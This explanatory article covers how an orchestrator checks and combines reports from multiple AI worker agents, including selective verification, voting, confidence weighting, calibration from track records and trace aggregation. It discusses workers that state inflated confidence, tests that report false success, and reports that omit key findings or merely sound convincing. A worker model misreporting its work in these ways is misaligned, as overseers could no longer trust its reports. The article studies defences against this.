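An invented example shows how much it can matter which claims an orchestrator checks. The orchestrator has eight minutes to check five claims before it advises a user on upgrading to Tarnbox 4. Harm is scored on a scale where 100 means the upgrade makes the user's files unreadable, and each check catches 90 percent of errors.

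| Claim | Chance it is false | Harm if false | Minutes to check | Harm prevented on average |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Version 4 opens the user's encrypted files | 20 percent | 100 | 6 | 18 |
| All the project's tests pass | 10 percent | 60 | 1 | 5.4 |
| The official guide lists no breaking changes | 15 percent | 40 | 1 | 5.4 |
| Version 4 is 40 percent faster | 30 percent | 5 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Version 4 came out in March | 5 percent | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

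Checking everything would take 13 minutes and prevent about 30 points of harm. The first three checks fit the budget exactly and prevent 28.8 points. Checking each claim with the same probability would take eight minutes on average and prevent 18.6 points.

Checking the most doubtful claims first does worst. The orchestrator would spend four minutes on the speed claim and no longer have the six minutes it needs for the encrypted files. The shorter checks it still had time for would bring the total to only 12.2 points.

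Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, found a similar advantage in a model of nine voting workers that sometimes fail together. In one setting, ranking checks by how much error they were expected to remove left 6.7 percent of verdicts wrong, while random checks at the same rate left 9.4 percent wrong. Ranking also did better than checking only close votes in that setting.

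In practice, the orchestrator has to estimate the chances in the table, perhaps from random checks of earlier reports, and how well each check works. Suppose it could rerun the worker's own test of the encrypted files in one minute, instead of spending six minutes on a check with a different tool. If it assumed the rerun would catch 90 percent of errors, it would expect to prevent 18 points of harm and save five minutes. But if the test has a fault that makes it report success on almost any file, the rerun might catch only 10 percent of errors and prevent 2 points of harm. The six-minute check would then be the better use of the time.

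## Trials of votes, confidence weights and track records

When several workers answer the same question, the orchestrator can compare their answers without checking any sources. The simplest rule is *majority voting*, which picks the most common answer. If nine workers each have an 80 percent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2 percent of the time.

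Voting also helps on real tasks. In *TRACE*, Zhou, Xiong and Tan (2026) ran search agents 16 times on each question from three benchmarks that need long web research. A single run was right 59.7 percent of the time, and the majority answer was right 75.5 percent. But at least one run had the right answer for 90.9 percent of the questions, so voting often missed a right answer that a run had found.

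Adding workers to a vote doesn't necessarily make the result more accurate. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, each worker gives the right answer with probability 0.2 and one of two wrong answers with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3. With 16 workers, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one is right. But as more workers vote, the more common wrong answer becomes more likely to win, even though the workers' errors are independent.

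### How a hierarchy can reverse a vote

Suppose nine workers in three branches try to find out whether Tarnbox 4 opens encrypted files. The lead of each branch reports the branch's majority answer to the orchestrator.

| Branch | Votes for the right answer | Votes for the wrong answer | What the lead reports |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| First | 3 | 0 | Right answer |
| Second | 1 | 2 | Wrong answer |
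| Third | 1 | 2 | Wrong answer |
| All nine workers | 5 | 4 | Wrong answer, by two branches to one |

Every lead reports accurately, but the orchestrator still picks the answer most workers rejected because the leads don't report how close each vote was. A summary can leave out a hedge in the same way.

In the November 2026 study behind the selective checks described earlier, Krishnamaneni went through all 512 ways nine workers can vote on a yes-or-no question. Reporting only branch majorities reversed the result in 54 of them, all 5–4 votes. That is about a fifth of all possible 5–4 votes. If each worker errs independently 20 percent of the time, the reversals raise the error rate of the final result from 2.0 to 3.0 percent.

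Each lead can fix this by reporting the number of votes on each side. The three leads' counts always add up to the full result, and the orchestrator still reads three messages instead of nine. For a question with more than two possible answers, each lead would have to report a count for every answer.

### When a unanimous vote needs checking

If the orchestrator can afford to check only some votes, the close ones look like the obvious choice. Krishnamaneni shows that this depends on how badly workers do when they fail together. In the model, workers usually err independently 20 percent of the time. In one case out of ten, a shared failure, such as a misleading source, makes most of them wrong. The model's formulas give these error rates for the majority answer:

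| Vote | Majority wrong if 80 percent of workers err in a shared failure | Majority wrong if 90 percent err |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 5–4 | 26 percent | 21 percent |
| 6–3 | 11 percent | 4 percent |
| 7–2 | 10 percent | 6 percent |
| 8–1 | 10 percent | 12 percent |
| 9–0 | 10 percent | 24 percent |

In the last column, a unanimous vote is less reliable than a 5–4 vote. Out of 1,000 cases, 900 are ordinary, and all nine workers agree on the right answer in about 121 of them. In the other 100, the shared failures, all nine agree on the wrong answer about 39 times, so about 39 of 160 unanimous votes are wrong.

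Which votes are best to check depends on the strength of the shared failure. Krishnamaneni compared checking every close vote (5–4 or 6–3) with checking the same number of votes at random, using a verifier that errs 2 percent of the time. With the milder shared failure, checking close votes left 7.9 percent of answers wrong, compared with 9.1 percent for random checks. With the stronger one, checking close votes left 10.0 percent wrong, compared with 9.4 percent for random checks, and the best ranked policy checked unanimous votes first.

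If the verifier shares the workers' failure and is always wrong in those cases, checking every vote in the milder setting leaves 11.8 percent of answers wrong, slightly more than not checking. These are calculations and involve no language models. To use them, an orchestrator would need a sample of questions with known answers to measure how often the majority is wrong at each margin.

### Weights for workers of known accuracy

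A majority vote treats all workers alike. If the orchestrator knows how accurate each one is, Bayes' rule gives the best weights. Take a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely beforehand, and suppose worker $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. A "yes" from that worker is $p_i/(1-p_i)$ times as likely when the answer is yes as when it is no. Independent votes multiply, so

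$$\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{votes})}{P(\text{no} \mid \text{votes})} = \prod_{i \text{ votes yes}} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \times \prod_{j \text{ votes no}} \frac{1-p_j}{p_j}$$

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. Each worker gets the weight

$$w_i = \log \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

and the side with the larger total wins. This weight is the *log-odds* of the worker being right.

One worker who is right 90 percent of the time outweighs two who are right 70 percent of the time. The odds for the first are $0.9/0.1 = 9$, and the combined odds for the other two are $(0.7/0.3)^2 \approx 5.4$. When the two disagree with the better worker, the better worker is right 62 percent of the time. If a third worker at 70 percent agreed with the two, their combined odds would rise to 12.7 and they would outweigh the better worker. Adding accuracies instead would wrongly favor the two workers over the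 better one, since $0.7 + 0.7$ is more than $0.9$. A worker at 50 percent gets no weight, and one below 50 percent counts against the answer it gives.

Agreement between workers is stronger evidence when there are more possible wrong answers. If there are $k$ possible answers and wrong workers are spread evenly over the incorrect ones, the weight becomes $\log\big(p_i(k-1)/(1-p_i)\big)$. With only three possible answers, the two workers at 70 percent together outweigh the one at 90 percent. But wrong workers often choose the same wrong answer, because models tend to share their mistakes.

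Inflated confidence quickly makes the rule fail, because the weight grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. Suppose one worker states 99 percent confidence but is right only 70 percent of the time, while two others state 90 percent and are right that often. If the two agree against the first, the rule still picks the first worker's answer, because its stated odds are 99 and theirs multiply to only 81. Yet the two are right in 97 percent of such disagreements. Adding plain confidences would have picked their answer, so the cruder rule can be safer when the numbers are unreliable.

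The rule also fails when workers share a source. Suppose three workers who are each right 70 percent of the time all repeat the same forum post. The rule gives them combined odds of 12.7, enough to overrule a worker who is right 90 percent of the time and tested the software. But the three votes rest on one piece of evidence, with odds of about 2.3, so the worker who tested the software is right in 79 percent of such disagreements. The orchestrator should count the post once, which it can do only if the reports include the source of each claim.

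### Correcting confidence from past results

Orchestrators rarely know a worker's accuracy, but they can estimate it from earlier outcomes. *MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026) describes a method that compares each model's stated confidence with how often that model was right.

The method sorts confidence into three bands (low, middle and high) and keeps two running averages for each model in each band. One is its accuracy $\hat{a}$, and the other is its average stated confidence $\bar{c}$. When the outcome of a task becomes known, with $o = 1$ for a right answer and $o = 0$ for a wrong one, the averages change as follows:

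$$\hat{a} \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\hat{a} + \alpha\, o \qquad\qquad \bar{c} \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\bar{c} + \alpha\, c$$

Here $c$ is the confidence the model stated for that task, and $\alpha$ is 0.04, so an outcome loses half its influence after 17 newer ones in the same band. The correction factor is $\hat{a}/\bar{c}$. If a model has been right 60 percent of the time when its confidence averaged 90 percent, the factor is 0.67, and a new stated confidence of 90 percent is corrected to 60 percent. Because a band with few outcomes gives a noisy factor, MARGIN blends it with the model's overall factor. The band's own factor has a weight of one fifth after 25 outcomes and one half after 100.

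Armstrong proves that counting failures more than successes, as a penalty for overconfidence, biases the estimate. If failures moved the average twice as fast as successes, the estimate for a model that is right 80 percent of the time would settle at about 67 percent.

MARGIN then weights each vote by its corrected confidence. It adds these weights directly instead of converting them to log-odds, so extreme values affect the result less, but the weights aren't the best possible even when the confidence estimates are right.

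Armstrong tested the method on 18 models that wrote programs and stated their confidence in them. On BigCodeBench, the hardest of three sets of tasks, models with higher average confidence tended to be less accurate. When one of two models was right and the other wrong, the more confident one was right only 42 percent of the time, which is worse than chance.

| Tasks | Right answer chosen with stated confidence | Right answer chosen with corrected confidence |
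| :- | :- | :- |
| HumanEval | 94.5 percent | 95.3 percent |
| MBPP | 87.9 percent | 92.3 percent |
| BigCodeBench | 13.9 percent | 27.9 percent |

The gain on HumanEval could be due to chance. The comparison also depends on how the vote breaks ties, because many models stated the same confidence, which left 78.5 percent of the tasks on BigCodeBench tied. Breaking ties at random changes the gains on the three sets to 8.8, 10.6 and 12.8 points. Two programs counted as the same answer only if their code was almost identical, so the trial probably tested picking the best model for each task more than it tested voting. Armstrong notes that the results don't show whether the team beats its strongest member working alone.

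In another test, nine of the models moved from easier programming tasks to BigCodeBench, and MARGIN carried over what it had learned. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 67 points without correction and 12 or 13 with MARGIN, which beat five other methods given the same feedback. But when MARGIN started on BigCodeBench with no history, four of those five did better.

The method also requires data on whether every model was right, including those whose answers the orchestrator didn't use. In a test that supplied only the outcome for the model with the highest corrected confidence, the gap after the move to BigCodeBench grew by 30 to 34 points. If the orchestrator rarely chooses a model, there are few new outcomes to correct that model's bad record. Occasional checks of rejected answers might help, but Armstrong didn't test this.

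Developers can also try to train models whose confidence is more useful. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, rewarded a small model for right answers and for a wider gap in confidence between promising and unpromising stages of its reasoning. Weighting its votes by confidence gave an average accuracy of 74.8 percent, compared with 73.3 percent for plain majority voting. The same weighting added only 0.4 points for a model trained on right answers alone, and it lowered accuracy by 0.8 points for a model trained to state its confidence in its output. These gains are small, and the method requires access to the model's internal states.

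### Combining answers, summaries or whole traces

An orchestrator can also read the competing reports and write a new answer. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, tested how much the orchestrator needs to read. They had an agent attempt each task eight times, then combined the attempts in several ways. The tasks came from six benchmarks, four where the agent must find a short answer and two where it must write a long report.

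The paper's own method, AggAgent, gives the aggregator tools for searching the traces. The aggregator first reads all eight final answers to see where they disagree. It then searches individual traces for keywords and reads the relevant steps in full, so it never has to load all eight traces into its context. The table shows average scores with three models, each of which both did the tasks and combined the results.

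| Method | GLM-4.7-Flash | Qwen3.5-122B | MiniMax-M2.5 | Added cost |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| One attempt | 30.0 | 40.2 | 44.0 | – |
| Pick the most confident attempt | 39.0 | 49.8 | 52.8 | None |
| Combine the final answers | 42.6 | 52.8 | 54.9 | 3.7 percent |
| Combine summaries of the traces | 41.2 | 51.7 | 53.9 | 41 percent |
| Search the traces (AggAgent) | 47.9 | 55.8 | 57.3 | 5.7 percent |

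The added cost is expressed as a share of the cost of the eight attempts. Combining summaries was the worst value, because a model had to read all eight traces in full and the result was still slightly worse than combining the final answers. Summaries hurt results most on long reports. On difficult medical questions, GLM scored 8.7 with one attempt, 7.4 with combined summaries and 28.0 with AggAgent.

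AggAgent's advantage was much smaller on questions with a short answer. On BrowseComp, MiniMax scored 71.3 with AggAgent and 70.7 by picking the most confident attempt, a difference of one question out of 150. Majority voting scored 60.7, and it doesn't work for long reports because no two are the same.

Whether stated confidence helped depended on the task. Confidence tracked correctness well on BrowseComp and a related benchmark, and less well on two others. On the two benchmarks of long reports, Lee and colleagues found essentially no correlation between confidence and quality, and picking MiniMax's most confident attempt gave slightly lower scores than a single attempt. An orchestrator that learned to trust a worker's confidence on factual searches would therefore have no good reason to trust it on long reports.

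Searching the traces worked even without the workers' private reasoning. When Lee and colleagues hid that reasoning but left the rest of the trace, such as tool calls and their results, GLM's average fell by 2.8 points and MiniMax's hardly changed. They also examined cases in which at least one attempt was right but AggAgent's answer was wrong. On the two benchmarks with the most such cases, AggAgent had usually found the decisive evidence but misread or ignored it. Only about a tenth of these failures came from not finding the evidence.

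### When the aggregator makes things worse

Zhou and colleagues got very different results from AggAgent. They used Qwen3-32B to combine 16 attempts by other models.

| Method | Average accuracy on long web research |
| :- | :- |
| Majority vote | 75.5 percent |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 76.7 percent |
| Combine the final answers | 76.6 percent |
| Combine summaries of the traces | 77.0 percent |
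| Search the traces (AggAgent) | 68.9 percent |
| TRACE | 78.6 percent |

The aggregator's ability probably explains much of the conflict with Lee and colleagues' results. Qwen3-32B is older than the models Lee and colleagues used, and searching traces takes many steps, each of which can go wrong. Zhou and colleagues also tried the still older Qwen2.5-14B as the aggregator on a set of shorter questions. It scored 18 to 34 percent with the three methods that write a new answer, compared with 39 percent for a single attempt and 47 percent for a majority vote. Unlike a vote, which only chooses among the workers' answers, an aggregator can replace a right answer with an error of its own.

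TRACE avoids this risk by always returning one of the existing answers. It is a small trained program that links attempts if they read the same document, then scores each answer using evidence from the trace of the attempt that produced it and related evidence from the other attempts. Without these links, its accuracy on long research fell from 78.6 to 72.7 percent. TRACE also needed far less computing than the other methods except voting. It processed 3,125 shorter questions in 0.27 hours of GPU time, compared with 3.3 hours for combining final answers and about 70 for AggAgent, although the AggAgent figure includes restarts and idle time.

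TRACE can't help when every attempt is wrong, and it needs training questions with known answers. But a better selector can get similar accuracy from far fewer attempts. On the shorter questions, TRACE was right 43.3 percent of the time with eight attempts, while a majority vote needed 64 attempts to reach 43.6 percent.

### Workers that share notes before they answer

In all these trials, the workers finished before anyone compared their answers. *AgentFugue* (Hu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) instead lets agents exchange notes while they work. Every agent attempts the whole task, and a separate model regularly condenses each agent's progress into a note on what it has established, tried and ruled out. The other agents can read these notes and ask for details. There is no orchestrator, and the final answer is the one with the highest stated confidence.

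With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, two agents sharing notes averaged 65.0 on three benchmarks. Two kinds of team with a central orchestrator averaged 57.3 and 57.6, and a single agent averaged 56.0. The comparison somewhat favors the note-sharing agents, because each could take up to 150 rounds, while subagents in the other teams could take up to 100.

Hu and colleagues also compared rules for choosing the final answer, but some of those results are hard to trust. In one test with two agents, majority voting scored 42.5 percent and picking the more confident agent's answer scored 50.0 percent. Under the paper's definitions, the two rules should always choose the same answer in a team of two, because majority voting uses confidence to break ties.

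Sharing notes also makes the agents' errors less independent. In one case, a team of three had to identify a building from eight clues, including its use as a prison in two wars and the size of its city. One agent found a prison farm in Texas that fitted an obscure clue about a man whose father had taught at a university. The notes recorded that the city was too small and that the farm probably didn't fit, but they also described it as the only confirmed match for that clue. The agent eventually called it the closest match and gave it as the answer with 65 percent confidence, but the right answer was Fort Henry. Hu and colleagues suggest marking such candidates as ruled out and blocking any final answer that has failed a firm requirement.

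### When a track record misleads

A record of outcomes is a better reason to trust a worker than its displayed model name, which swayed orchestrators in an earlier experiment. But the record describes past tasks, and new ones may be different. Before correction, the models in Armstrong's test had a gap of 9 to 18 points between confidence and accuracy on the easier programming tasks, and of 67 points on BigCodeBench. A record from the easier tasks would have made them look far more reliable than they were on BigCodeBench. After such a change, it matters how quickly the record adapts. When Armstrong lowered $\alpha$ from 0.04 to 0.005, so that old outcomes counted for longer, the gap that remained after correction rose from 13 to 47 points in one test.

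A model can also change while its name stays the same. Armstrong kept the models fixed, so the results don't cover this case. Suppose an upgrade raises a worker's accuracy from 60 to 90 percent. With $\alpha$ at 0.04, the estimate would on average reach only 75 percent after 17 more outcomes in the same band. It would be safer to start a new record for each version and use the old record as a rough first guess.

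Short records are unreliable even when nothing changes. A worker that was right 9 times out of 10 could plausibly have a true accuracy of anywhere from about 55 percent to nearly 100 percent. Its odds in a weighted vote could then be anywhere from about 1.2 to 400. A worker that was right 5 times out of 5 would get infinite weight if the orchestrator took its record literally. A common fix is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 6 out of 7, or odds of 6. To have an 80 percent chance of telling a worker with 90 percent accuracy from one with 80 percent, the orchestrator needs about 200 outcomes for each.

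Many reports have no outcome to record. Tests can show whether a program works, but nobody has an answer key for a report on whether a company should enter a new market. Scoring workers by how often they agree with the majority rewards those that share the common mistakes, and scoring them by the reader's satisfaction rewards reports that sound convincing. The orchestrator can still record narrower facts, such as how often a worker's cited pages exist and support its claims, but a worker with a good record on those could leave out a finding that would have changed the decision.
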